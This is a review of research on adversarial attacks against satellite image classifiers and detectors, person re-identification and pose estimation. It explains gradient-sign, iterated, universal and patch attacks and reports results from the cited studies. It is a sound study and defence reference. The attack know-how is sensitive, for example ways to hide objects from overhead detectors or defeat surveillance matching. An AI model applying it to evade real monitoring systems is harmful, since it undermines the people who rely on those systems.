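# Adversarial attacks on satellite image analysis, person re-identification and human pose estimation

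## The three tasks and how an adversarial attack works

An adversarial attack on a vision model is a deliberate change to an image, or to the scene in front of a camera, that makes the model give a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The change is often too faint for a person to notice, which is why the effect surprised researchers when Christian Szegedy and colleagues described it in neural networks in 2014. They studied image classifiers, as has most later work. From 2017, researchers also attacked models for three more specialised tasks: locating human joints in a picture, reading satellite and aerial images, and matching a person across surveillance cameras.

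Any such attack works backwards from the model's output to the pixels, and the outputs of these three tasks have little in common.

### Overhead imagery: classes and boxes

Overhead imagery means pictures taken from above by satellites, aircraft or drones. Two kinds of model analyse it. A scene classifier takes one image tile and gives a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as airport, farmland or harbour. An object detector gives a list of boxes, each with a class ("ship", "small vehicle") and a confidence score. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) tests both kinds under attack and lists environmental monitoring, transport, urban planning and disaster management among the uses of overhead imagery.

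Accuracy is enough to score a classifier, but a detector needs mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a true box reaches a set threshold. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. All predictions for one class are then ranked by confidence. At each rank, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision is the average of precision over evenly spaced levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes. In the evaluation code for COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with annotated objects and people, Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin (2015) use 101 recall levels and also average over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95.

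An attack can lower a detector's mean average precision (mAP) by removing correct detections or by adding confident false ones. Someone trying to hide an aircraft only needs the correct detection removed, so we can't tell from a drop in mAP alone whether the aircraft would stay hidden.

### Re-identification: a ranking by distance

Person re-identification starts from one image of a person, the probe, and searches for the same person in a store of images from other cameras, the gallery. A neural network F turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers. The system then ranks the gallery by distance from the probe's embedding, commonly the squared Euclidean distance:

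$$d(p,x)=\lVert F(p)-F(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, describe two usual ways to train F. One treats every person in the training set as a class and trains an ordinary classifier. The other, the triplet loss, takes an anchor image *a*, another image *b* of the same person and an image *n* of somebody else, and penalises the network unless the matching pair is closer by at least a margin *m*:

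$$[\,d(a,b)-d(a,n)+m\,]_+$$

The brackets with the plus sign mean that negative values count as zero. Whichever loss is used to train the network, the training classes are useless at search time because the people in the gallery are new. Market-1501, a standard benchmark, has 750 people for training and 751 others for testing.

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches whose first result shows the right person. On Market-1501 it rose from 44.4% in 2015, when the data set appeared, to 93.8% for the best system that Bai and colleagues cite. The task's second score is again called mAP, but here it is the mean of the average precision over all searches. If the gallery holds three images of the right person, and they rank 1st, 4th and 6th, precision at those places is 1/1, 2/4 and 3/6, so the average precision of this search is 0.67. If an attack pushes the last two images down to 50th and 100th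 place, average precision falls to 0.36, which lowers mAP, but rank-1 accuracy does not change.

### Pose: a position for every joint

A pose estimator predicts the position of each keypoint (a body joint or landmark) in an image of a person. COCO uses 17 keypoints, from the nose to the ankles. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (Shah, Jain and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two main designs. A regression model such as DeepPose condenses the image into a feature vector and computes the coordinates directly from it. A heatmap model produces one map per keypoint. It is trained to predict a map with a smooth bump at the keypoint's true position, and at test time the highest point of the predicted map gives the position. *Rethinking Keypoint Representations* describes the heatmap design as the de facto standard.

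When an image contains several people, top-down systems first detect each person, crop the image to that person's box and estimate one pose per crop. Bottom-up systems find all the joints in the image at once and then group them into bodies. A top-down system inherits its detector's weaknesses, since it estimates no pose for a person the detector misses.

PCKh, the simpler of the two common scores, is the share of visible joints that land within half a head size of their true position. Object keypoint similarity, or OKS, gives partial credit:

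$$\mathrm{OKS}=\frac{\sum_i \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{d_i^2}{2s^2k_i^2}\right)\delta(v_i>0)}{\sum_i \delta(v_i>0)}$$

Here *d* is the distance in pixels between the predicted and the true joint, *s*² is the area of the person in the image, and δ(*v* > 0) is 1 for labelled joints and 0 for the rest. The constant *k* sets the tolerance for each type of joint. Ronchi and Perona (2017) explain in *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation* that *k* reflects how consistently human annotators click on that type of joint, measured on 5,000 images that several people had labelled. Annotators agree much more closely on where an eye is than on where a hip is.

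Suppose a person covers 10,000 pixels, so that *s* = 100, and has three labelled joints, each predicted 10 pixels from its labelled position. Dollár and Lin's code lists a spread σ for each joint and sets *k* = 2σ.

| Joint | k | Tolerance s·k | Similarity at 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.050 | 5.0 pixels | 0.14 |
| Wrist | 0.124 | 12.4 pixels | 0.72 |
| Hip | 0.214 | 21.4 pixels | 0.90 |

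The mean, which is the pose's OKS, is 0.58. COCO counts a pose as correct if its OKS reaches a threshold, and it averages precision over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. This pose passes at 0.50 and 0.55 and fails at the other eight. With a head size of 40 pixels, PCKh would pass all three joints. If an attack then moves the predicted wrist 60 pixels off, the wrist's similarity drops to nearly zero and the OKS drops to 0.34, so the pose fails at every COCO threshold.

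That example has only three joints, and an attack is harder when more are labelled. With all 17 labelled and a perfect pose to begin with, an attack has to ruin nine joints before OKS falls below 0.5. Ruining a single wrist leaves OKS at 0.94, even if the application needs only that wrist.

The score also depends on the kind of error. Ronchi and Perona sorted the mistakes of the two best systems in the 2016 COCO challenge into small jitter, left-right inversions, swaps with another person's joint, and misses, where the predicted point is near no joint. Correcting the misses raised average precision by about 15%, compared with about 4% for the inversions. Jitter was the most frequent error but had little effect on OKS. An attacker who wants a low score should therefore try to cause misses.

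### From the gradient to an altered image

A classifier learns by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. The loss is usually *L* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the true class. It is 0.1 at *p* = 0.9 and 4.6 at *p* = 0.01. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss. Both gradients come from the same backpropagation routine, so the attack takes hardly more computation than a training step.

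Which way is uphill, if no pixel value may change by more than ε? Write *g* for the gradient, with one entry per pixel value, and δ for the change to the image. For small changes,

$$L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+\sum_i \delta_i g_i$$

Each term of the sum depends on one pixel value only, so the attacker can maximise them one by one. Where the gradient is positive, add the full ε; where it is negative, subtract it. The size of the gradient drops out and only its sign remains. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

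$$x^{*}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The number ε is the perturbation budget. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, ε = 8 lets the attack change each pixel value by up to 8, or about 3% of the range. The attack clips any result that falls outside the scale.

The attack shifts every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss, so many tiny effects add up. The predicted rise is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each one changes the loss by just 0.00001 per grey level on average, the predicted rise with ε = 8 is about 12, which would take the true class from near certainty to a probability of a few in a million.

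Goodfellow and colleagues concluded more broadly from this that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too much like linear functions. Later evidence weakens that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traces exactly where a network's linear behaviour changes between an image and its FGSM version, and reports more changes in the adversarial direction than in a random one. FGSM can still work despite this, because it only needs the slope at the starting image to point roughly the right way, which is a much weaker requirement than a linear network.

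Curvature does limit what one long step can do. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, FGSM gave classifiers on ImageNet, the large photo collection behind much of this research, an error rate of about 63 to 69% for budgets anywhere from 2 to 32. Sixteen times the budget bought almost nothing. The obvious repair is to take many small steps and measure the slope again after each:

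$$x^{*}_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{*}_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{*}_t,y)\big)\Big),\qquad x^{*}_0=x$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. This method is called iterated FGSM, I-FGSM or IGSM. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same loop, usually with a random starting point within that limit. A momentum version averages the gradients of earlier steps to keep the direction steady.

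Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces *y* with the desired class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that class. Other methods, such as DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, search for the smallest change that changes the predicted class, without a preset budget. Mei and colleagues point out that these methods produce less visible perturbations, while attacks that use up a fixed budget cause errors more reliably.

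### What the attacker knows

All these formulas use the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but can query the model many times with slightly different images and estimate the gradient from its outputs. Alternatively, the attacker can train or download a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and hope that the result also fools the real target. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Shah and colleagues suggest that this happens because different networks rely on similar low-level image details.

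A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that fools a model on most images to which it is added, so the attacker also doesn't need access to the particular image. To compute the pattern, the attacker adds up small signed gradient steps from a set of training images, keeping the running total within ε. Most of the computation is done once, in advance, and afterwards the attacker only has to add the pattern to each image. Shah and colleagues call a universal perturbation made with a substitute model "doubly black-box", because the attacker needs neither the target network nor the image.

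None of these attacks alters the model. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, use this to distinguish them from poisoning and backdoor attacks. A poisoning attack adds bad examples to the training data to corrupt what the model learns. A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in the model, so that the model works normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input.

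### From the file to the scene

A digital attack changes the image file after the camera has recorded it. The attacker needs access to satellite data somewhere between the sensor and the analyst's model, or to a surveillance system's video feed or gallery. A physical attack changes the scene before the victim's camera records it. Wei and colleagues divide a physical attack into four steps: compute the pattern digitally, manufacture it, let a sensor capture it, and see whether the model fails. The attacker may alter the object, the camera, or the space between them, for instance with projected light.

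Noise with ε = 8 over a whole image is useless for this. Nobody can spread it over a landscape, and a camera would not record it faithfully anyway. Hence the adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to a small area:

$$x^{*}=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot p$$

The mask *M* is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and *p* is the pattern. The budget now limits where the image can change. A pixel inside the mask may take any value, and pixels outside it must stay the same. Mei and colleagues list penalty terms that attackers commonly add to the loss. One penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, which cameras blur, another penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and sometimes a third pulls the pattern towards a natural-looking image.

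A patch that works in one photograph may still fail when the camera moves a metre to the left. The standard answer is expectation over transformation, or EOT, from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Rather than maximise the loss on one image, the attacker maximises its average over random transformations *t* drawn from a chosen distribution *T*:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),y\big)\big]$$

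In practice, each step samples a few random rotations, scales, viewpoints and brightness levels, applies them to the current pattern, and averages the gradients. For solid objects, the transformation includes the 3D rendering itself. The EOT paper used this method to make what it calls the first 3D adversarial objects, which fooled classifiers in the physical world from a wide range of viewpoints. The method's weakness is that the attacker has to guess which conditions to include in *T*. A pattern that works on average over those conditions may fail in fog, at a steeper angle, or when the camera is so far away that the patch covers only a few pixels.

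Physical attacks are also unevenly spread across tasks. Wei and colleagues list 46 main physical attack methods up to September 2022, of which one targets person re-identification and none targets pose estimation.

### Where the classifier recipe needs changing

FGSM assumes a single label, a loss that rises when the label is wrong, and free access to every pixel. Each of the three tasks violates at least one of these assumptions. In re-identification, pushing an image across a class boundary may barely change its distance to other images. Pose estimation has no equivalent of the least likely class that an attacker can target in a classifier, so Shah and colleagues had to pick target poses at random from those with a PCKh of zero against the true pose. They also could not easily attack a top-down system from end to end, because gradients do not pass back through the cropping step between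 the detector and the pose model.

| Model | Output | Loss the attacker can use | What the attacker can touch | Between scene and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo classifier | A probability per class | The training loss | The file; an object in view | Lens, sensor, lighting |
| Overhead classifier or detector | Class probabilities, or many boxes with confidences | The training loss; for hiding an object, the confidence of every box on it | The file; roofs, vehicle tops, nearby ground | Great distance, coarse resolution, atmosphere, image processing |
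| Re-identification model | An embedding, then a ranking | Distance between embeddings | Probe or gallery files; clothing | Several cameras with different angles and light; cropping |
| Pose estimator | A heatmap or coordinates per joint | Error in the heatmaps or coordinates; distance to a chosen pose | The frame; clothing, objects near the body | Camera, body movement; cropping in top-down systems |

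## The first attacks on pose estimators, 2017 to 2021

Researchers attacked pose estimators before they turned to satellite images or re-identification. In *Houdini* (2017), Cisse, Neverova and colleagues presented what they call the first successful attacks on a deep model for human pose. Their method also fooled speech recognisers and segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. All three tasks are scored with measures that have no gradient for an attacker to follow.

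### A score without a slope

PCKh counts a predicted joint as correct if it falls within a set distance of the true position. If that limit is 20 pixels, an attack that moves a predicted wrist from 5 to 12 pixels off doesn't change the score. The score changes only when a joint crosses the limit, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and attacks usually target the model's training loss instead. For many heatmap models, this loss is the squared error between the predicted heatmap and an ideal one. It has a usable gradient, but it can rise a long way without moving the predicted joint.

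A made-up heatmap for a right wrist might have just three places: the true right wrist, the left wrist and a spot in the background. Their ideal values are 1, 0 and 0, and the model reports the place with the highest value.

| Heatmap | Right wrist (true) | Left wrist | Background | Squared error | Reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Right wrist |
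| After one step | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.31 | Right wrist |
| True peak flattened | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.56 | Right wrist |
| Left wrist ahead | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.56 | Left wrist |

One step raises the squared error almost sixfold but leaves the predicted wrist position at the same pixel. The last two heatmaps have nearly the same error, but only one of them changes the joint's predicted position.

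More steps help because the gradient changes as the heatmap changes. The gradient of the squared error at any place is twice the current error there. On the clean image, the gradient is 0.40 at the left wrist and −0.20 at the true one. After one step it is 0.70 and −0.80, so the next step gives both places much more weight. FGSM computes its direction only once, on the clean image, so it can't use these updated gradients.

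Cisse and colleagues replaced the squared error with a loss tied to the score itself:

$$\bar{\ell}_H(x,y)=P_{\gamma\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\big[\,g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)<\gamma\,\big]\cdot \ell(\hat y,y)$$

Here *g*(*x*, *y*) is the network's score for the true answer, which in pose estimation comes from the heatmap value at the true position, and *g*(*x*, ŷ) is its score for a rival answer. The factor ℓ is the real penalty for giving the rival answer, and γ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The probability varies smoothly with the two scores, so the product has a usable gradient. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the substitute stays below the real penalty, and it approaches that penalty as the rival's score rises further above the true answer's.

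For the rival, the attack takes the highest point of the heatmap that lies more than half a head size from the true position. The gradient with respect to the heatmap is then

$$\pm\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;e^{-(g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y))^2/2}\;\ell(\hat y,y)$$

with the minus sign at the true position, the plus sign at the rival, and zero everywhere else. If the left wrist in the made-up example is far enough away to count as a miss, with a penalty of 1, the push on the clean heatmap is −0.31 at the true wrist and +0.31 at the left one. The attack spends nothing on the background.

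Cisse and colleagues tested this on a stacked hourglass network, which repeatedly shrinks its representation of the image to coarse features and enlarges it again, refining the heatmaps each time. On 3,000 validation images from MPII, a standard collection of annotated photographs of people, the Houdini loss reduced PCKh to zero after about 100 steps, while the squared error had not done so after 300. The squared error also changed the images more, with a final root-mean-square difference of 0.0093, against 0.0048 for Houdini. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these differences are about 2.4 and 1.2 grey levels out of 255.

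They also made the network swap its predicted poses for pairs of images, so that it reported a standing person as lying down. The new loss, Houdini, helped much less here. Putting half the joints on the target pose took a change of 0.0049 with Houdini and 0.0050 with the squared error. The difference is probably small because a targeted attack with the squared error already specifies where the new peak should be, unlike an untargeted one.

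The predicted skeletons looked plausible overall even at a PCKh of zero. The network confused left and right limbs or combined joints from several people. Pose estimators also make these mistakes on ordinary images, so a person glancing at the output might not suspect an attack.

### From one step to a hundred

Results from one hourglass network are weak evidence about pose estimators in general. Shah and colleagues compared six models, designed between 2014 and 2018, on MPII and COCO, using ordinary gradient-sign attacks on the training loss. Only DeepPose predicts coordinates directly. Two of the others are stacked hourglasses, one with two stacks and one with eight, and a third is an attention hourglass, which adds a mechanism that relates neighbouring image regions. Chained Predictions finds the joints one after another, using those it has already found. The deeply learned compositional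 model (DLCM) also predicts bones and larger body parts as an intermediate step in locating the joints.

Because the models differ in clean accuracy, Shah and colleagues report the percentage of its clean PCKh that each one keeps under attack. All their figures for single people in this section come from MPII. With a budget of ε = 8:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| One step, untargeted | The least affected model keeps about 75% of its clean PCKh |
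| Ten steps, untargeted | The least affected model keeps about 20% |
| 100 steps, untargeted | Every model keeps less than 5% |
| 100 steps, targeted | About 90% of joints land on the target pose |

The rows all use the same budget and differ only in the number of steps. By their reading of earlier work, about ten steps at this budget are enough to make classifiers fail completely, whereas pose models often needed a hundred.

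Shah and colleagues used random target poses with a PCKh of zero against the true pose. They liken these to the most unlikely pose for the image, but a copy of the true skeleton moved sideways by one head size would also score zero, so some targets may have been fairly easy. Targeted attacks still needed 20 steps, compared with ten for untargeted attacks, and their best step size was about a third as large. An untargeted attack can take large steps in any direction that raises the loss, while a targeted one has to find an image within the perturbation budget that produces one particular pose.

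### Heatmaps against coordinates

DeepPose, a regression model, lost more accuracy than most of the heatmap models, but the models differed in many ways besides their output. To isolate the effect of the output type, Shah and colleagues tested regression and heatmap versions with the same ResNet backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features. After a ten-step attack at ε = 8, the heatmap version kept 17.3% of its clean PCKh and the regression version kept 6.8%.

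If anything, the regression model had an advantage in this comparison, because it started from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet and the heatmap model with 17.3% did not. A second heatmap model with ImageNet pretraining did better still and came close to DLCM, the most robust of the six models.

Shah and colleagues offer two reasons. First, a regression model's loss measures how far the predicted coordinates are from the truth, so raising the loss moves the joints further away, and moving them far enough lowers PCKh. The heatmap loss is more loosely connected to the score, as the wrist example shows. Second, a heatmap can only give positions inside the image, while regressed coordinates can fall anywhere. Under attack, DeepPose produced some skeletons that no human body could form.

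If heatmap models resist attacks because the attacker is using a poor loss, their advantage would shrink with a better one. Cisse and colleagues had already shown that a better loss breaks an hourglass network faster and with less noise. A fair test would be to attack both designs on the same backbone, using a loss tailored to the score. Until someone runs that test, the comparison of 17.3 with 6.8 is good evidence about gradient-sign attacks on the training loss but weaker evidence about the designs.

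Differences among the heatmap models were smaller. At the same setting, DLCM kept 21.6%, the eight-stack hourglass 18.5% and the two-stack version 15.6%. Shah and colleagues suggest that DLCM benefits from having the structure of the skeleton built in. Chained Predictions was the weakest heatmap model, perhaps because it passes an error in one joint on to all those that follow.

The attack's details mattered about as much as the network's architecture. An hourglass network produces heatmaps after every stack, and an attacker can include all of them in the loss. Doing so raised the share of joints matching the target pose from 66.3% to 80.5% for the two-stack network and from 60.5% to 73.0% for the eight-stack network.

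### One pattern for every image

These attacks all compute a new perturbation for each image. Shah and colleagues also tested universal perturbations, which apply one fixed pattern per model to every image. With ε = 16, these patterns reduced PCKh on validation images to an average of 9.9% of its clean value. Ten-step attacks computed separately for each image reduced it to about 8%, so the fixed patterns were almost as effective. About 2,500 training images, a tenth of the full set, were enough to compute a pattern that reduced PCKh to 18% of its clean value.

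With the contrast turned up, the patterns made for heatmap models show what look like arms, legs and other body parts scattered across the picture. A heatmap model searches the image for things that look like joints, and the pattern adds false ones. On many different photographs, the attacked network predicted much the same skeleton, often resembling a figure in the middle of the pattern, although the attack had no target pose. The pattern for DeepPose contains no recognisable body parts.

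Shah and colleagues then added each model's pattern to the other models' input images. The table gives each attacked model's PCKh at ε = 16 as a percentage of its PCKh on clean images. The diagonal entries show the results for each model under the pattern made for it.

| Attacked model | 8-stack pattern | Attention pattern | DLCM pattern | 2-stack pattern | Chained pattern | DeepPose pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
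| 8-stack hourglass | 9 | 53 | 57 | 68 | 63 | 87 |
| Attention hourglass | 42 | 11 | 58 | 72 | 68 | 85 |
| DLCM | 47 | 60 | 13 | 74 | 67 | 85 |
| 2-stack hourglass | 52 | 75 | 70 | 16 | 52 | 89 |
| Chained Predictions | 78 | 83 | 81 | 78 | 11 | 75 |
| DeepPose | 74 | 75 | 75 | 76 | 42 | 3 |

Patterns transfer best between related networks. The eight-stack hourglass pattern roughly halves the scores of the other hourglass models, but Chained Predictions and DeepPose keep about three quarters of theirs. Among the patterns made for other models, only the one from Chained Predictions sharply lowers DeepPose's score. Shah and colleagues built both models on a ResNet-34 backbone, and this similarity may matter more here than whether a model outputs heatmaps or coordinates.

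Averaged over the foreign patterns, the attacked models kept between 62% and 78% of their clean score, even with a budget of 16, at which many people notice the noise. The paper's conclusion that an attacker with neither the model nor the image can easily make pose estimators useless is therefore too strong. An attacker who happens to pick a close relative of the target model does considerably better.

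### Hips, necks and extra people

The damage is very uneven over the body. Averaged over the six models, iterated untargeted attacks left these percentages of the clean score for each joint:

| Hip | Ankle | Knee | Wrist | Elbow | Shoulder | Head | Neck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 35 |

Shah and colleagues think the cropping of the training images explains this. The head is in nearly the same part of most crops, so a network learns to predict it there, while limbs appear all over the picture. The joints ranked differently under targeted attacks, which moved 82% of hips to the target position but only about half of heads and wrists. Wrists were therefore easy to dislodge but hard to move to a chosen position.

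When an image shows several people, the model must also determine how many there are, which gives an attacker another way to do harm. Shah and colleagues attacked a bottom-up model, HigherHRNet, and a top-down model, HRNet, on the first 1,000 COCO validation images. In the top-down system, they attacked only the person detector.

| | Bottom-up | Top-down |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision kept, one step, ε = 8 | 52% | 70% |
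| Average precision kept, ten steps, ε = 1 | 8% | 52% |
| Average precision kept, ten steps, ε = 8 | 0.7% | 7% |
| People reported per image, clean | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| People reported per image, ten steps, ε = 8 | 119 | 12.3 |

The images contain about 2.3 people on average. Under attack, the bottom-up model's heatmaps filled with dozens of peaks for noses and other joints, which the grouping step then assembled into people. The design does not limit the number of people. Neither system had found anybody in one photograph of giraffes, but after a single attack step both reported human skeletons on the animals.

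The attacks did not target the top-down system's pose network, so its figures are a lower bound on the damage, as Shah and colleagues point out. The table therefore can't show which approach is safer, even though the top-down system appears more robust in it.

They also attacked a model that estimates joints in three dimensions. It finds the joints in the image with an hourglass network and then regresses the depth of each. Ten steps at ε = 8 against the depth branch alone raised the average joint error on Human3.6M, a set of indoor motion recordings, from 60 to 360 millimetres. An untrained network with random weights has a similar error, between 300 and 400 millimetres. The result is consistent with the weakness of regression in the two-dimensional tests, though it comes from a single model.

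### Visible noise and simple defences

Shah and colleagues tested how noticeable the changes were by showing 36 people 31 pairs of images, each with the original next to the altered version. The participants rated each difference as imperceptible, perceptible but not annoying, or annoying. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how likely a random viewer is to notice the change in a random image.

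| Budget ε | Noticed | Found annoying |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | Almost never |
| 4 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 48% | 10% |
| 16 | 78% | 25% |
| 32 | 98% | 37% |

At ε = 8, the budget used for most of the results above, a viewer with the original alongside has about an even chance of noticing the noise. Somebody watching a video feed has no original to compare it with and would presumably notice less. Most viewers in the study could see the difference made by the universal patterns at ε = 16.

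Shah and colleagues also tried a few defences that need little computation. They report that smoothing the image worked well against both image-specific and universal perturbations. Mirroring helped only against image-specific noise. Models kept 5 to 10% of their score under the original noise and 70 to 75% when the noise was mirrored. Universal perturbations did the same damage when mirrored, because the scattered limbs in them still look like limbs when flipped.

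The tests show that these perturbations are fragile when the attacker has not prepared for smoothing or mirroring. They do not show how well the perturbations would work if the attacker had. Both operations have gradients, so an attacker who knows about them can include them when computing the noise, just as expectation over transformation includes rotations and changes of light.

Detecting an attack from the output proved harder than expected. Shah and colleagues had hoped that attacked skeletons would look unrealistic, as attacked segmentation maps do, but their 2019 workshop paper reports that most looked like possible human poses, in line with what Cisse and colleagues had seen. The peaks in the heatmaps also kept their usual smooth shape. In the extended version of the study, the average divergence from an ideal peak was 0.00064 on clean images, 0.00090 after untargeted attacks and 0.00102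 after targeted ones. Shah and colleagues consider the difference too small to detect attacks reliably, but that also depends on how far the values for single images overlap, which the averages don't show. They also observed that targeted attacks often left two peaks in a heatmap, one at the true joint and one at the target. A detector might look for the extra peak, but it would have to distinguish it from one caused by a second person in the photograph.

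### Were pose models "relatively robust"?

Shah and colleagues describe pose estimators as more robust to attack than classifiers and segmentation models. Their main evidence is that a single FGSM step reduced the pose models' PCKh by roughly 30%, whereas in earlier work by other researchers it had reduced segmentation models' scores by about 80%.

The two scores are not equally strict. Segmentation uses intersection over union, which gets worse with every wrongly labelled pixel. Under PCKh, errors of up to half a head size don't count. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for some of the gap, and attribute another part to the hourglass design, which processes the image at several scales. Their test on groups of people suggests that the choice of score matters. It used average precision based on OKS, and one step at ε = 8 left the bottom-up model with only 52%. That model also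 had a different design and a harder task, so the comparison is rough.

More steps remove what is left of the advantage. After a hundred steps within the same perturbation budget, every single-person model in the study had lost over 95% of its score. A hundred steps take ten times as much computation as ten, but that is easily feasible for an attacker who has the weights and the image file. *Houdini* had reached a PCKh of zero two years earlier. *Vision-Based Human Pose Estimation via Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, cites an attack that reduced an hourglass network's score on PCK, a similar metric, from 89.4 to 0.57. "Relatively robust" is a fair description of a heatmap model attacked with one gradient step and scored leniently, but not of the same model attacked with many steps.

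Newer architectures are also vulnerable. In *Local imperceptible adversarial attacks against human pose estimation networks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked HigherHRNet and two other recent models, DEKR and ViTPose, with full access to their weights. They were surprised to find that older iterative attacks worked well on ViTPose, which uses a transformer instead of the convolutional networks of the earlier studies. Their own method alters only about 4% of the pixels, chosen because they affect the heatmaps and lie in busy parts of the image, where the eye is less sensitive. However, they let each of those pixels change by up to ten times as much as in the ordinary attacks.

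Fewer studies examined defences. Wang et al. (2021), in *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness*, proposed a training method called AdvMix, but tested it on corrupted images rather than on attacks tailored to the model. Most studies of pose attacks used single photographs, as Mroczek and Kepski (2026) note in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, which introduces an attack on video that needs no gradients.

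## Digital attacks on satellite image classifiers from 2018

A satellite scene classifier gives the same kind of output as an ordinary photo classifier, so an attacker who can edit the image file can use FGSM unchanged. The attack is harder if the attacker can't edit the file. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) began with this harder case in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, which they believed was the first study of adversarial examples for visible-light satellite images. All their tests were digital but designed to imitate an object lying on the ground.

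### A coloured square seen from orbit

The study used images from Functional Map of the World, a dataset with several views of each place and 63 classes of buildings and land use. It kept 66 places with at least eight usable views each. The DenseNet classifier had labelled all of these views correctly before the attack.

The attack lays an opaque square over the centre of the scene. The square consists of half-metre tiles, and the optimisation chooses one colour for each. Every satellite image comes with a record of how much ground one pixel covers, which determines how large the square should appear. A single square has to work on several views of the place, so Czaja and colleagues minimised a sum over those views:

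$$\min_{p}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[L\big(t_i(x_i)\oplus t_i(p),\,y'\big)+\lambda\,d_i\Big]$$

Here *t*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the *i*-th image of the place, *t*ᵢ(*p*) is the square as it would appear in that image, ⊕ lays the square over the scene, and *y*′ is the class the attacker wants. The penalty *d* favours colours close to those of the ground underneath and edges that follow the edges in the scene. The method is related to expectation over transformation, but uses real satellite passes instead of random rotations and lighting changes.

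The target classes were crop field, hospital, office building and park.

| Side of the square | Views used to design it | Classified as the target | Classified wrongly in any way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

The gain from using four views instead of one may be less impressive than it looks, because Czaja and colleagues measured success over each whole sequence, apparently including the views they had used to design the square. A square that worked only on those views could score up to 12.5% with one view and up to 50% with four. Most of the targeted successes may therefore come from images the attacker already had. In one sequence, a square made the classifier label a helipad as an office building, then failed on the next, nearly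 identical image.

Causing any error was easier than causing a specific one. With one design view, the largest square caused errors in 50.8% of images, so at least 38 percentage points came from views not used in the optimisation. Some of these errors may have occurred simply because a 50-metre square hides whatever is in the middle of the scene, but the experiments did not include a plain square of the same size for comparison.

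Czaja and colleagues also listed the difficulties an attacker on the ground would face. One satellite image can span 11 kilometres, so the attacker can't make a faint change to the whole picture. When the satellite returns days later, there may be haze, the sun may be lower or the crops may have changed colour. Buildings have height, so a pattern that fits a roof from one angle runs over its edge from another. A sensor that records more than visible light also limits which materials will work. However, satellites follow known orbits and have predictable viewing angles, which helps the attacker. The tests avoided most of these difficulties by treating the ground as flat and using only images with little cloud, a high sun and a camera pointing less than 30 degrees from straight down.

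### Two networks that behaved very differently

In *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) altered the image files directly, which is the easier case. They used FGSM and its iterated version against InceptionV1 and ResNet50 networks fine-tuned on three collections of aerial and satellite scenes. They counted an attack as successful only if the network classified the original image correctly and the altered image incorrectly, both with confidence above 0.7.

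| Data set | Classes | Images per class | InceptionV1, one step | InceptionV1, iterated | ResNet50, one step | ResNet50, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | 21 | 100 | 0% | 0.8% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| CLRS | 25 | 600 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | 45 | 700 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

(For the iterated attack on InceptionV1 with NWPU-RESISC45, the paper prints a rate of 11.11%, but its own count of 94 successes in 25,200 images gives 0.4%.)

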